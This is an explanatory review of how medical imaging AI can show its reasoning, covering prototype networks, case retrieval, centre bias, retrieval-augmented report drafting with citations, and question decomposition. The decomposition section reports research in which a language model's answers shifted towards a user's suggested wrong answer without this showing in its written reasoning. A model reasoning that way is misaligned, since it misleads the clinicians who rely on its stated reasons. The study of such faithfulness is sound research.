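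$$y^{\text{mal}}=-16\,y^{\text{circumscribed}}-10\,y^{\text{indistinct}}+6\,y^{\text{spiculated}}$$

Anyone with the similarities and the weights can use a calculator to check the arithmetic behind the decision. These values provide a much better trace than a heatmap, which does not show that arithmetic.

Explaining predictions by comparison with past cases seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, but the test set was small. Barnett and colleagues had 1,136 images from 484 patients, but they excluded masses with obscured edges and one rare type, and tested the network on only 78 images. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), on which guessing scores 0.5. The network scored 0.951 at identifying the type of edge, and an ordinary network scored 0.947. At predicting malignancy, it scored 0.84, compared with 0.87 for an ordinary network and 0.91 for radiologists, who had more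 information about the patients. With so few images, the margins of error for the three malignancy scores overlap.

They first applied the original ProtoPNet to the mammograms and got high validation accuracy, but the prototypes matched areas with no medical relevance. So a built-in explanation does not prevent a model from learning shortcuts, although in this case it did expose one. A radiologist then marked the relevant edges on 30 images, and they penalised matches elsewhere during training. In the final model, 94% of the most strongly matching area lay within the lesion, compared with 51% for the original ProtoPNet. On a stricter measure, which counts only the part of the edge that the radiologist had marked, the final model reached 41%. *FPN-IAIA-BL* (Yang, Kishore and colleagues, 2024) later extended the design to prototypes of different sizes.

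The weak point is the measure of similarity. A neural network produces the 512 numbers, and nobody can tell from them why two patches lie close together. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype models, notes that some matches don't look similar to people, and that it is unclear whether a score reflects colour, shape or something else. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a radiologist compared 30 image patches with the prototypes they had matched most strongly and judged only 20 of the pairs clinically similar.

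The review suggests changing one property of the image, such as its colour, and checking whether the prototype still matches. *CheXtriev* applies a related test to retrieved X-rays, hiding one anatomical region at a time and measuring how far the cosine similarity falls. If hiding the shoulders lowers the similarity but hiding the heart barely does, the match probably has little to do with heart disease.

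### MUP-Net and its nine readers

In *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system for improving clinical breast ultrasound*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2024) built a prototype network called MUP-Net and tested it with radiologists. It combines ordinary greyscale ultrasound (B-mode), colour Doppler, which shows blood flow, and elastography, which shows tissue stiffness. The data came from 1,440 lesions, all with pathology results, in 1,348 patients at two Chinese hospitals.

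MUP-Net has ten prototypes for each kind of image. The developers allowed only fairly clear-cut cases to serve as prototypes. For B-mode, benign prototypes had to come from lesions that radiologists had given a low rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast findings, and malignant ones from lesions with a high rating. Each prototype's weight starts at 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the other, and training then adjusts it. With only one malignant prototype at a similarity of 2.4, one benign prototype at 0.69, and the starting weights, the totals would be:

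$$\text{malignant}=2.4-0.5\times0.69\approx2.06\qquad\text{benign}=0.69-0.5\times2.4=-0.51$$

The final step converts the difference between the two into a probability, here about 93% for cancer.

On the test lesions, the network's AUC was 0.902. It detected 75.2% of cancers and correctly cleared 91.8% of benign lesions. Nine radiologists with one to 18 years of experience then assessed 120 of these lesions, half of them malignant. They first worked alone, then could revise their answers after seeing MUP-Net's probability, six matching prototypes and each prototype's contribution to the score.

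Accuracy at telling benign from malignant lesions rose by an average of 7.5 percentage points for the three least experienced readers and 2.5 points for the three most experienced. Biopsy recommendations for benign lesions fell for six of the nine readers, by 3.3 to 16.7 points, and rose for two. (The paper's text gives seven decreases, but its figures for individual readers show six.) For malignant lesions, biopsy recommendations rose for three readers, fell for one and stayed the same for five. Three of those five had already recommended a biopsy for every cancer.

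The results are encouraging, but they don't show how much the prototypes helped. The readers saw the same lesions twice, and a second look can improve accuracy without any AI. They also saw the probability alongside the prototypes, though Yan and colleagues report that in an additional test readers did better with both than with the probability alone. All the images came from one make of scanner, so the results may not carry over to other equipment.

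In the questionnaire, individual readers judged that the prototypes corresponded to the new lesion in 77% to 97% of cases. When MUP-Net's prediction was wrong, most readers rejected the prediction and the contribution scores but still tended to accept the prototypes as similar. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that prototypes can act as a second check on the AI, but it also means that a convincing prototype is weak evidence that the prediction is right.

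### Looking up evidence for each patient

A prototype network chooses its few examples during training, and unusual patients may not resemble any of them. Lian, Zhou and Qin (2026), in *Evidential Reasoning Advances Interpretable Real-World Disease Screening*, use a larger collection instead. Their system, EviScreen, keeps one bank of patches from normal images and another from images with disease. For each patch of a new image, it retrieves the nearest patches from both banks. A further network combines the new and retrieved patches to compute the prediction.

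Lian and colleagues tested EviScreen on photographs of the retina, chest X-rays and close-up images of skin. The table shows the percentage of healthy cases that each system identified as healthy at a threshold that caught at least 95% of diseased cases.

| Test set | EviScreen | Ordinary fine-tuned network | Prototype network (CIPL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSIEC (retina) | 94.7 | 88.0 | 87.3 |
| RIADD (retina) | 72.9 | 65.3 | 64.9 |
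| CheXpert (chest X-ray) | 84.0 | 79.8 | 68.1 |
| Derm12345 (skin) | 90.3 | 84.4 | 82.0 |

The thresholds came from the test results, but a hospital has to choose one in advance, so the figures for all three systems would probably be lower in practice.

Lian and colleagues ran a coarse version of the removal test by taking out the retrieval step altogether. The share of healthy cases cleared fell from 94.7% to 92.7% on JSIEC and from 72.9% to 61.9% on RIADD, so the retrieved patches contribute to the predictions, more on RIADD than on JSIEC. This doesn't show that the patches shown to a doctor affected the prediction for that patient. To test that, someone would have to delete those patches from the banks and run the image again, which requires no retraining.

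EviScreen's trace is also harder to follow than MUP-Net's. The retrieved patches pass through several layers that mix them with each other and with the new image, so no single weight gives a patch's share of the score. The system also displays a map of abnormal areas, but it uses a simpler calculation on the same banks, subtracting each patch's average distance to its diseased neighbours from its average distance to its normal ones. This calculation produces the score in a training-free variant of EviScreen, but not in the main version.

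### Similar in what respect?

A pathologist may care about the shape of the glands in one case and inflammation in the next, and a fixed measure of similarity can't adapt to that change. Cai and colleagues found in interviews that pathologists also wanted to see the closest matches with *different* diagnoses, to make sure they hadn't missed an alternative. A plain list of nearest neighbours may not include any cases with a different diagnosis.

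SMILY lets pathologists refine a search by cropping to the region that matters, picking good examples from the results, or moving a slider to ask for more or less of a feature, such as fused glands. Moving the slider shifts the new image's embedding along the direction that separates images with the feature from images without it, then reruns the search. About 20 labelled examples were enough to find a usable direction.

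Twelve pathologists each assessed six difficult prostate images, using SMILY for half and an ordinary results page for the other half. On a seven-point scale, they rated the usefulness of the images they found at 4.7 with SMILY and 3.7 without it. They also rated SMILY as more capable, at 6.0 compared with 4.7. Cai and colleagues found no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy, though the study was too small to detect a subtle one. Some pathologists also used the sliders to investigate how the search worked and to tell its errors from their own, which they couldn't have done with a fixed list.

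General-purpose similarity measures can also miss details that matter in radiology. Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues (2026) note in *QureRadEmbed* that comparisons between radiology reports can overlook the side of the body, the lobe of the lung, or the size and severity of a finding. They work for Qure.ai, which makes radiology software, and trained a model to capture these details. Given the findings from a CT report, the model ranked the matching conclusion first 42.9% of the time, up from 31.4% before the training.

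### Neighbours from the same hospital

The most serious known failure is matching cases by equipment instead of disease. Hospitals stain tissue differently and use different scanners, which affects the embedding. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten pathology models on 2,000 tissue patches from five cancer types and five medical centres. They found each patch's 50 nearest neighbours and calculated a robustness index by dividing the number that shared its cancer type by the number that shared its centre. If 30 neighbours shared the cancer type and 40 shared the centre, the index would be 0.75.

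Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. The consequences were worst when a vote among neighbours gave the wrong cancer type. For the model Phikon-v2, the closest neighbours behind the wrong answer came from the same centre as the patch more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. A pathologist who saw those neighbours might take them for evidence about the tumour, although they mostly show where the slide was made.

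This can distort predictions as well as explanations. If one hospital receives mostly advanced cancers, a benign slide from that hospital may have mostly malignant neighbours. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) found that slide classifiers consistently became less accurate as hospital and diagnosis became more closely linked in the data.

Newer work has reduced the problem. PathoROB, a benchmark described in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), covers 28 biological classes from 34 centres. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites an analysis by Kömen and colleagues in which 20 models had robustness scores of 0.463 to 0.877 and none was fully robust. These scores aren't directly comparable with de Jong and colleagues' figures. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), fine-tuning raised the PathoROB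 score of every model tested, towards about 0.9.

Radiology has similar risks, since X-rays of patients lying in bed may match each other whatever the patients' diagnoses. The usual way of scoring retrieval can hide this. For example, *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) counts a retrieved mammogram as correct if it has the same label as the new one. By this measure, a match based on the scanner would count as a success whenever the labels happened to agree.

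### Gaps, errors and changes in the archive

A nearest-neighbour search always returns cases, even if none in the archive is similar. If the archive holds only two examples of a rare tumour, at least three of any five neighbours must be something else. Showing the similarity scores helps, as does leaving out cases that score below a minimum.

EviScreen's training-free variant can also fail on rare diseases. Suppose a patch of a common lesion has a distance of 6 from the normal bank and 2 from the diseased bank, so it scores 6 − 2 = 4. A patch of a rare lesion might have distances of 9 and 8.5, and score only 0.5. The rare lesion looks less like healthy tissue than the common one does, but it scores lower because it doesn't resemble anything in the diseased bank either.

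Wrong labels matter most when the vote is close. If one of the three benign masses in the earlier example was actually malignant, a correct archive would have given the opposite result. Barnett and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both used pathology results to establish which lesions were malignant, which makes such errors less likely. Labels taken from radiology reports are less reliable. *CXR-Retrieve* (2026) uses chest X-ray labels that are mostly blank because the reports didn't mention the finding. Its main evaluation accepts a blank label as a match in searches for images without that finding. The paper warns that this may overestimate how well such searches work, and also reports a stricter test that requires a confirmed negative.

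Every case on the screen is a real patient's image. Removing the name may not protect the patient's identity if the disease is rare and the hospital is small. Lian and colleagues call for strict privacy safeguards wherever hospitals store patient data for such a system. A patient may also ask the hospital to delete her scan. Deleting it from a searchable archive is easy but can change later predictions. In a prototype network, deleting the picture leaves the prototype's numbers in the model, so the developers have to remove the prototype as well. This need not reduce performance much. When Barnett and colleagues cut their prototypes from 15 to 11, the AUC for the type of edge fell by only 0.004.

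Even routine additions to the archive can make an earlier explanation impossible to reproduce. Suppose the hospital adds a newly confirmed cancer with a similarity of 0.91 to the mass in the example. The new case replaces the fifth neighbour, which was benign, and the vote changes to three to two for cancer, though nothing about the patient has changed. Replacing the embedding network can change every neighbour at once, and a newer network is not always more robust. Phikon-v2 had a robustness index of 0.74, compared with 0.84 for the original Phikon. To reconstruct an explanation later, a hospital needs the identities of the retrieved cases, their similarity scores, their labels at the time, and the versions of the network and the archive. If it has since deleted one of those patients' scans, it can still show that the case counted towards the result, but nobody can check whether the two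 images looked alike.

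## Reports and answers that cite retrieved documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) retrieves text, such as guidelines, journal articles or earlier radiology reports, and a language model uses that text to write its answer. The answer can cite its sources, so a radiologist can open and read them. This is easier than judging whether scans from a search of past cases resemble the current one, but it shows only that a source supports a sentence, and the model might have written the same sentence without the source.

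Developers usually add retrieval to give a model more knowledge, and the citations are a side benefit. Large language models (LLMs) "only know as much as they are taught", says radiology resident Dane Weinert in *Enhancing LLM Performance with Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America. With retrieval, a hospital can add a new guideline to the document collection without retraining the model.

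### From a question to a cited answer

*RadioRAG* (Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that fetches radiology pages from the web as each question arrives. *Agentic large language models improve retrieval-based radiology question answering* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2025) uses the same design as a baseline and describes its steps. A language model picks up to five keywords from the question, and the system uses them to find articles on Radiopaedia, a peer-reviewed online reference. The system cuts the articles into overlapping passages of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns the passages and the question into embeddings. It then adds the three passages most similar to the question, measured by cosine similarity, to the prompt. The prompt tells the model to answer from these passages or to say that it doesn't know.

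To search from a scan, the system can use the image's embedding as the query and fetch the reports that radiologists wrote about similar scans.

A change at any step can change the answer, so a hospital that wants to reproduce an answer needs a record of each one.

| Step | What to log | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Form the query | The question or image, the keywords, and the model and prompt that produced them | Different keywords find different articles |
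| Search | The collection, its version, the date and any filters | Nobody can tell whether a newer guideline was available |
| Rank | The embedding network's version and the candidates with their scores, including those that just missed the cut | The log can't show what the system left out |
| Write | The exact passages in order, the full prompt, the model's version and settings, and the output | The model may write something else next time |
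| Cite | The passage behind each statement, with its source and publication date | A link to a long article doesn't show which sentence to check |

The log must include the text of each retrieved passage as well as the link, because a web page can change after the search. Retrieval can also return outdated guidelines, because an old guideline and its replacement often share most of their wording and ranking by similarity does little to favor the new one. The system therefore has to filter out withdrawn versions explicitly, and a reviewer can use the publication dates in the log to check that it did.

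### Whether the source supports the sentence

Two scores measure how well citations support an answer. Citation precision is the share of cited statements that their sources support. Citation recall is the share of all statements needing a source that have a citation which supports them:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{statements with a supporting citation}}{\text{statements with any citation}}\qquad\text{recall}=\frac{\text{statements with a supporting citation}}{\text{statements that need a source}}$$

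Suppose an answer makes ten statements that need a source. Eight have a citation, and a reviewer who opens the sources finds that six of the citations support their statements. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%. If the system cited only its safest statement and the source supported it, precision would be 100% but recall would be 10%, so neither number is enough on its own.

In *Enhancing Large Language Models with Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Weinert and Rauschecker, 2025), the system correctly cited 18 of 21 retrieved references (86%). With so few references, the true rate could plausibly be from about 64% to 97%. Because the count is of references, it doesn't show how many statements had no citation.

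A citation can support an answer and still be irrelevant to the patient. For example, an answer about a child may accurately report a guideline for adults. Comparing the answer with the guideline would reveal no error, but the advice may be wrong, so a reviewer has to check separately whether the source applies to the patient.

These scores work better for answers to questions than for draft reports, because most sentences in a report describe the patient's own scan. Only the image, not an article or earlier report, can support a statement like "there is a nodule in the left lung".

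### Whether the source influenced the answer

A reviewer can check whether a cited source supports an answer by reading both, without running the model. To test whether the source influenced the answer, someone has to run the model again with a different source.

Suppose an answer recommends a repeat CT scan in 12 months and cites a guideline with the same interval. A tester changes "12 months" to "6 months" in a copy of the guideline and reruns the system with everything else unchanged. If the answer changes to 6 months, the guideline determined the figure. If it stays at 12, the figure probably came from the model's training or another passage, and the model added a citation that happened to match.

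A tester can also remove the source. For a model that gives probabilities, the influence of document $d$ on answer $a$ is

$$I(d)=P(a\mid q,D)-P(a\mid q,D\setminus\{d\})$$

where $q$ is the question and $D$ is the full set of retrieved documents. If the model gives its answer a probability of 90% with the guideline and 88% without it, the influence is 0.02, and the citation says little about where the answer came from. If the probability drops to 35%, the influence is 0.55.

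If two guidelines contain the same recommendation, the tester should also remove both at once, as with similar past cases. Removing text shortens the prompt, which can itself affect the output. Replacing the text with an unrelated passage of the same length avoids this. If the model's word choice is partly random, the tester also needs to run the unchanged prompt several times to see how much the answer varies.

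An answer can be wrong even when the cited source supports it and determined what the model wrote. For example, the system may retrieve an outdated guideline that the model then follows closely.

### RaR and its two sets of questions

Wind and colleagues built a more elaborate system called RaR (radiology Retrieval and Reasoning) for multiple-choice questions. One of their examples describes a patient with a mass in the left atrium of the heart and offers four diagnoses, including a myxoma (a benign tumour) and a blood clot. RaR takes these steps:

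1. A language model condenses the question into key clinical terms.
2. A supervisor module plans a report with one section for each possible answer.
3. A research module for each answer searches Radiopaedia, rewording the query if the results are poor. After four failed attempts, it records that it found too little evidence.
4. Each research module writes a section with the evidence for and against its diagnosis, and links to the articles.
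5. The supervisor module adds a neutral introduction and conclusion.
6. The model under test reads the question and the report, and picks an answer.

RaR keeps a shared record of the plan, the retrieved evidence and the drafts, and saves each report as soon as it is complete. The record and saved reports contain much of what a reviewer would need.

The study tested 25 language models on 104 expert-written questions and 65 questions in the style of German board examinations. The table shows the average accuracy. The figures for the 56 questions with poor material follow from the paper's other results.

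| Questions | Without retrieval | With RaR |
|---|---|---|
| All 104 expert questions | 67% | 75% |
| 48 for which RaR found relevant material | 68% | 81% |
| Other 56 | about 66% | about 70% |
| 65 board questions | 81% | 88% |

The single-step baseline reached 69% on the expert questions, so most of the improvement came from the more elaborate search and the report.

The difference between the 48 and the 56 questions is rough evidence that the models used the material they were given. Accuracy rose by 13 percentage points where the material was relevant and by only about 3 or 4 where it wasn't. These figures describe groups of questions, so they can't show which individual answers depended on the report.

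On the 56 questions for which a radiologist had judged the retrieved material irrelevant, the models still answered about 70% correctly, and GPT-5, one of the strongest models in the test, got 47 right. These correct answers must have come largely from what the models had learned in training (or from lucky guesses among four options), but the reports in their prompts still had links to Radiopaedia. A citation is therefore weaker evidence of where an answer came from when the model is stronger, because a stronger model is more likely to answer correctly without the report.

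The material was judged irrelevant if it contained even one incorrect or off-topic item, so some of the "irrelevant" reports may have helped a little.

Relevant material didn't guarantee a right answer either. Wind and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer given despite relevant material, and they report an average rate of about 9% across all 104 questions. Only 48 of those questions had relevant material, and on those, the models were wrong about a fifth of the time.

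RaR's citations are also limited as explanations because they show where a report's statements came from, but not which statements the model under test relied on, if any. GPT-4o-mini wrote every report, and the model under test only chose an option after reading it. MammoSeek similarly separates the explanation from the decision.

The multiple-choice format also makes the search easier than it would be in practice. RaR looks up each option in turn, so it always looks up the right diagnosis. A doctor with an unusual scan has no such list, so the system would first have to generate the diagnosis. Wording also seems to affect the search. RaR found relevant material for 74% of the board questions, compared with 46% of the expert questions, probably because board questions use more standard phrases.

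The six largest models, which probably have more than 200 billion parameters (numerical weights), gained little, and their improvement was not statistically significant. A small model, Qwen 2.5-7B, improved from 55% to 71%. For a hospital with a large model, the main reason to use retrieval is therefore the citations, which makes the influence test more important. RaR is also slow, increasing the average time per question from 54 seconds to 324.

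A radiologist on the research team also answered the 104 questions and scored 51% unaided and 68% with the retrieved material. This suggests that the material was useful to a person, but the result comes from one reader, who had already seen the questions once and also rated the material's relevance for the study.

RaR and the system with the 18 correct citations answered text questions and didn't have to read images. The questions describe the scan in words, so somebody has already interpreted it, and retrieval can't correct a mistake in that interpretation. If someone misread the heart scan and described the mass as sitting on a valve, RaR would search with the wrong description. It could then return accurate support for papillary fibroelastoma, a tumour that typically grows on valves, with citations that would all pass the support test.

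### Draft reports written from other patients' reports

*Concept-Enhanced Multimodal RAG* (Salmè, Siciliano and colleagues, 2026) describes CEMRAG, a system that drafts reports on chest X-rays. It embeds the new X-ray, finds the three most similar ones in an archive, and gives their reports and the new image to a vision-language model.

Similar X-rays can belong to patients with different problems, so the retrieved reports may mention findings that the new patient doesn't have. CEMRAG tries to limit this with a list of keywords. The developers took the 200 most common two-word phrases from past reports, such as "endotracheal tube", and embedded each one. For a new X-ray, the software looks for a small set of phrases whose embeddings add up to something close to the image's embedding:

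$$\alpha^*=\arg\min_{\alpha\ge 0}\ \lVert C\alpha-v\rVert_2^2+2\lambda\lVert\alpha\rVert_1$$

Here $v$ is the image's embedding, each column of $C$ is the embedding of one phrase, and $\alpha$ holds the phrases' weights. The software first centres and rescales the embeddings. The first term penalises a poor match. The second penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty.

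The system adds the five phrases with the largest weights to the prompt, with an instruction to treat sentences in the three retrieved reports as more relevant if they contain any of these phrases. The phrases do not affect which reports the system retrieves.

Salmè and colleagues tested this on two public collections, MIMIC-CXR and the much smaller IU X-ray. For both, the retrieved reports came from MIMIC-CXR. A program checked each draft and the radiologist's report for 14 labels, such as pneumonia, and compared the results. The table gives the F1 score for one of the two models, LLaVA-Med. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and both missed and invented findings lower it.

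| Added to the image | MIMIC-CXR, no extra training | MIMIC-CXR, fine-tuned | IU X-ray, no extra training | IU X-ray, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.255 | 0.470 | 0.063 | 0.326 |
| Keywords | 0.401 | 0.476 | 0.122 | 0.336 |
| Three reports | 0.498 | 0.477 | 0.377 | 0.468 |
| Keywords and three reports (CEMRAG) | 0.502 | 0.488 | 0.387 | 0.501 |

In the models without extra training, most of the improvement came from retrieval. Adding the keywords to the reports raised the score by only 0.004 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.010 on IU X-ray, and the results are given without margins of error. The clearest benefit was on IU X-ray after fine-tuning, where the score for the five most common findings rose from 0.356 to 0.526. The other model's score rose less in the same comparison, from 0.395 to 0.439.

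The full system does not outperform both simpler methods on every measure, although the paper claims consistent improvements over them. After fine-tuning on MIMIC-CXR, the keywords alone scored 0.188 and the full system 0.177 on a measure that also compares the locations of findings.

One of the paper's examples shows how another patient's details get into a report. The X-ray showed a breathing tube, a catheter in the right jugular vein and a cloudy area in the right upper lung. Given the three retrieved reports but no keywords, LLaVA-Med added a catheter on the left and congested blood vessels, neither of which is in the radiologist's report. It also wrote that the findings were similar to "the earlier study" and that the breathing tube had been "slightly advanced". The model had only one image of this patient, which couldn't show whether the tube had moved.

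With the keywords, the generated report no longer mentioned the left catheter, but it still included the congestion and still said the tube had moved. It now placed the tube's tip "2.2 cm above the carina", where the windpipe divides. The radiologist had written 2 cm and mentioned no movement. Salmè and colleagues count the tube's position as correct, which is fair for the distance, but the whole phrase looks copied from another patient's report. Copying a plausible sentence about a tube is dangerous because staff may act on it.

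A tester could look for such sentences by replacing the three reports with three others and running the model again on the same image. The tube's position in the image hasn't changed, so if the sentence about its movement disappears or changes, it probably came from the reports. A simpler safeguard is to flag any comparison with an earlier scan when the system didn't receive one.

Retrieval can also cause a model to omit a finding. In another example, the X-ray showed cloudy areas at the base of both lungs, but the model with retrieved reports wrote that the lungs were clear. Adding the keywords, which included "lung base", restored the finding to the report.

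The keywords themselves are a weak trace. Only 31% of them appeared in the radiologist's report on the same image, though a keyword may describe something real that the radiologist didn't mention. Common phrases also aren't always findings. One X-ray received the keyword "appropriate clinical", evidently from the stock phrase "in the appropriate clinical setting". Another received "overt pulmonary", from which the model given only keywords wrote that the patient had overt pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs), which the radiologist had not reported. Radiologists often write "no overt pulmonary edema", and the "no" may have been lost because the developers' list left out very common English words.

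CEMRAG can also display a heatmap for each keyword. In the examples, the map for "endotracheal tube" follows the tube. But the heatmaps come from the image network inside LLaVA-Med, while a different image network picks the keywords, so a plausible map doesn't explain why the system chose a keyword. It also can't show that the keyword led to the sentence. Salmè and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave the language model's part to future work.

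### Medical concepts instead of reports

*GraphRAG-Rad* (Safari, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids copying from other patients by retrieving general medical knowledge from PrimeKG, a network of about 129,000 medical terms joined by more than four million relations. The system turns a chest CT image into a query, retrieves the 20 closest terms and uses them with the image to write a report. It also displays a path through the terms, such as from ground-glass opacity to viral pneumonia to COVID-19.

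Safari and colleagues come closest to a source-swapping test. They compared the full system with one that received a random set of terms and one that received none. They scored the drafts with BLEU-4, which rises with the number of four-word sequences that a draft shares with the radiologist's report. The full system scored 0.625, the version without terms 0.535 and the version with random terms 0.512. Random terms lowered the score more than removing the terms did, so the source seems to affect the text. It is less clear whether this was a true swap, because Safari and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the system for each comparison. BLEU-4 also rewards matching phrases more than correct findings, so a draft that left out the "no" before "pleural effusion" would score only slightly lower.

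The path through the terms, which looks like a chain of reasoning, simplifies what the network does. At each step, the network combines all the retrieved terms with different weights, but the display shows only the term with the largest weight. Safari and colleagues say they have not measured whether the paths are medically correct. They also tested the system on only 109 images, from a collection focused on COVID-19.

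One part of the system, described as a check on hallucinations, decides how much weight to give the image and the retrieved terms. In one case, the image had poor contrast and the system's image network leaned towards "normal", while the terms pointed to an infection. The system gave the terms 75% of the weight. This may have been right, but the terms weren't independent evidence, because the system had retrieved them with a query from the same image. If the network misreads an image, the system can retrieve the wrong terms and treat them as confirmation.

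*RAD* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) retrieves documents before training rather than when a patient arrives. For each disease, it fetches ten documents from guidelines, research articles, textbooks and encyclopedia pages, and a language model condenses them into one summary, which the developers check by hand. Training then moves the embeddings of patients with a disease closer to the embedding of that disease's summary, and the network uses the summaries again when it predicts.

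Across four collections of chest, eye, skin and brain data, *RAD* beat the next-best method by 2.2 to 3.1 percentage points, averaged over seven measures. For the chest, eye and skin collections, the input included a written report with the image, so those results don't measure how well RAD would read an image alone.

Li and colleagues also measured "guideline recall", the share of relevant laboratory tests that receive more than a set amount of the network's attention (the weights with which it combines parts of its input). A test is relevant if the disease's summary lists it and it appears in the patient's record. This measure has little to do with citation recall. It rose from 25% without RAD to 66% with it. They present this as evidence that the guidelines drive the decisions, but a network can give a test result a large weight without the result changing the diagnosis. A better check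 would be to change the result and run the network again, or to swap one disease's summary for another's.

RAD can't cite a source for an individual patient as RaR can. It merges ten documents into a summary and converts the summary into numbers, so even a developer with a complete log can trace a prediction back only to the summary for that disease. RAD is also harder to update. When a guideline changes, RaR can find the new version at its next search if Radiopaedia has updated its article. With RAD, the developers have to write a new summary and probably retrain the network, because the old summary shaped its weights.

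## Splitting a diagnosis into findings and sub-questions that can be checked

With RAD's merged summaries, a doctor can't check one piece of evidence and see what it contributed. Another approach is to divide the question into separate tasks. A system could measure a lung nodule, compare it with the last scan and look up the patient's history, then record each result and base its recommendation on them. A radiologist who doubts the recommendation can then look for the result that is wrong.

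### Small questions with little context

AI safety researchers call this factored cognition. Ought, a research non-profit, defines it on its *Factored Cognition* project page as breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. Ought asks readers to imagine they have 15 minutes to answer a question and 100 very fast copies of themselves to do parts of the work. Each copy can delegate to 100 more, and none needs to know the whole problem.

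Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) turned a similar idea into a training method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person takes a hard question, asks a model a series of sub-questions and combines the replies. The model then learns to produce the person's final answer directly, which makes it a better assistant for the next round. The experiments covered only five toy computing problems and used a program in place of the person. Christiano and colleagues state that training discards the tree of sub-questions and that the finished model will generally reach its answers in some other way. A hospital that wants the tree as a trace of the diagnosis therefore has to run the sub-questions for every patient.

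*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes software, developed at Ought, that answers questions about scientific papers in separate steps and keeps a record of each. To find out which placebo a trial used, one step finds the relevant section of the paper and another reads the answer from it. If the result is wrong, a developer checks the record to see whether the software picked the wrong section or misread the right one, then improves or further divides the step that failed and tests again. Compared with simpler versions that divided the work less, accuracy rose from 25% to 65% at describing placebos and from 53% to 70% at judging whether participants had followed their treatment. The developers could tell when a result was wrong because they had the correct answers. A radiologist doesn't have the correct diagnosis to compare with, so she can use the record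 to check each step but not to learn that something went wrong.

Limiting the context given to each step can also make the record more faithful. When a model writes all its reasoning in one go, anything in the prompt can influence any sentence. If the referral mentions suspected cancer, the model may lean towards calling the nodule's margin spiky without mentioning the referral. The referral can't influence a separate call that receives only the enlarged image and a question about the margin. If the final step receives only the recorded answers, nothing else about the patient can affect the recommendation.

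In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested this on 1,200 non-medical questions with one language model. They compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with two methods that use sub-questions. In the first, the model wrote and answered all the sub-questions in a single context. In the second, it answered each sub-question in a separate context and then combined the answers.

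| | Ordinary reasoning | Sub-questions, one context | Sub-questions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a mistake was added to the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Writing sub-questions alone made the final answer depend much more on the written steps, but it did not protect against the user's suggestion, which did more damage than with ordinary reasoning. Only answering the sub-questions in separate contexts reduced this damage. It did not remove the effect completely, probably because the model still had the original question, including the suggestion, when it chose the sub-questions and combined the answers.

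Using separate contexts lowered accuracy by about four percentage points compared with ordinary reasoning. Some sub-questions made no sense without the rest of the problem, and the model sometimes repeated them instead of rewording them. These effects may be larger or smaller in current models, since this one dates from 2023.

### A lung nodule as a tree

Suppose a CT scan shows a lung nodule in a patient who was also scanned 180 days earlier. The hospital follows a rule invented for this example, which is much simpler than a real guideline. The hospital repeats the scan after 3 months if the nodule's margin is spiky or its volume is doubling in under 400 days. Otherwise it waits 6 months for a high-risk patient and 12 months for anyone else.

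| Sub-question | What the step receives | Answer | Who or what can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a nodule? | Nearby slices in three planes | Yes, not a blood vessel | A radiologist or a second model |
| How large is it? | The nodule's outline | 7.0 mm | A measuring tool, once a person accepts the outline |
| What is its margin like? | An enlarged image | Smooth | A radiologist |
| How fast is it growing? | Both sizes and both dates | Doubles in 270 days | A radiologist for the match between scans, a calculator for the rest |
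| Is the patient at high risk? | The health record | Yes, a former heavy smoker | Anyone who opens the cited entry |
| When is the next scan? | The answers above and the rule | In 3 months | A program that applies the rule |

The doubling time comes from the two diameters, $d_1$ and $d_2$, and the number of days between the scans, $t$. For a roughly round nodule, volume rises with the cube of the diameter, so

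$$T=\frac{t\,\ln 2}{3\,\ln(d_2/d_1)}$$

If the nodule grew from 6.0 to 7.0 mm in 180 days, its volume doubles in about 270 days. If the earlier diameter was 6.5 mm instead, the doubling time is about 561 days and the next scan is due in 6 months rather than 3.

An error of half a millimetre in an old measurement therefore changes the recommendation, while an error about the margin or the patient's risk would not, because the growth rate alone triggers the early scan. The software can find which answers matter for this patient by changing each one in turn and reapplying the rule, which is hard to do with a paragraph of free text. It can then put those answers first on the radiologist's screen.

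Using a fixed rule for the last step also avoids the mistakes language models make when they combine correct answers. Reppert and colleagues cite 2022 work by Press and colleagues in which models got the final answer wrong on about 40% of the questions where they had answered every sub-question correctly. Newer models are probably better, but a program that applies a written rule doesn't have this problem.

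### Findings first, diagnosis second

A concept bottleneck model builds a simpler version of the tree into a neural network. The first stage, $g$, turns the image $x$ into scores for named findings. The second stage, $f$, computes the diagnosis from those scores alone:

$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c)$$

Suppose a model gives a nodule 0.8 for a spiky margin, 0.9 for growth and 1.0 for a position in the upper lobe. With made-up weights, the total is

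$$-3+2.5(0.8)+2(0.9)+1(1.0)=1.8$$

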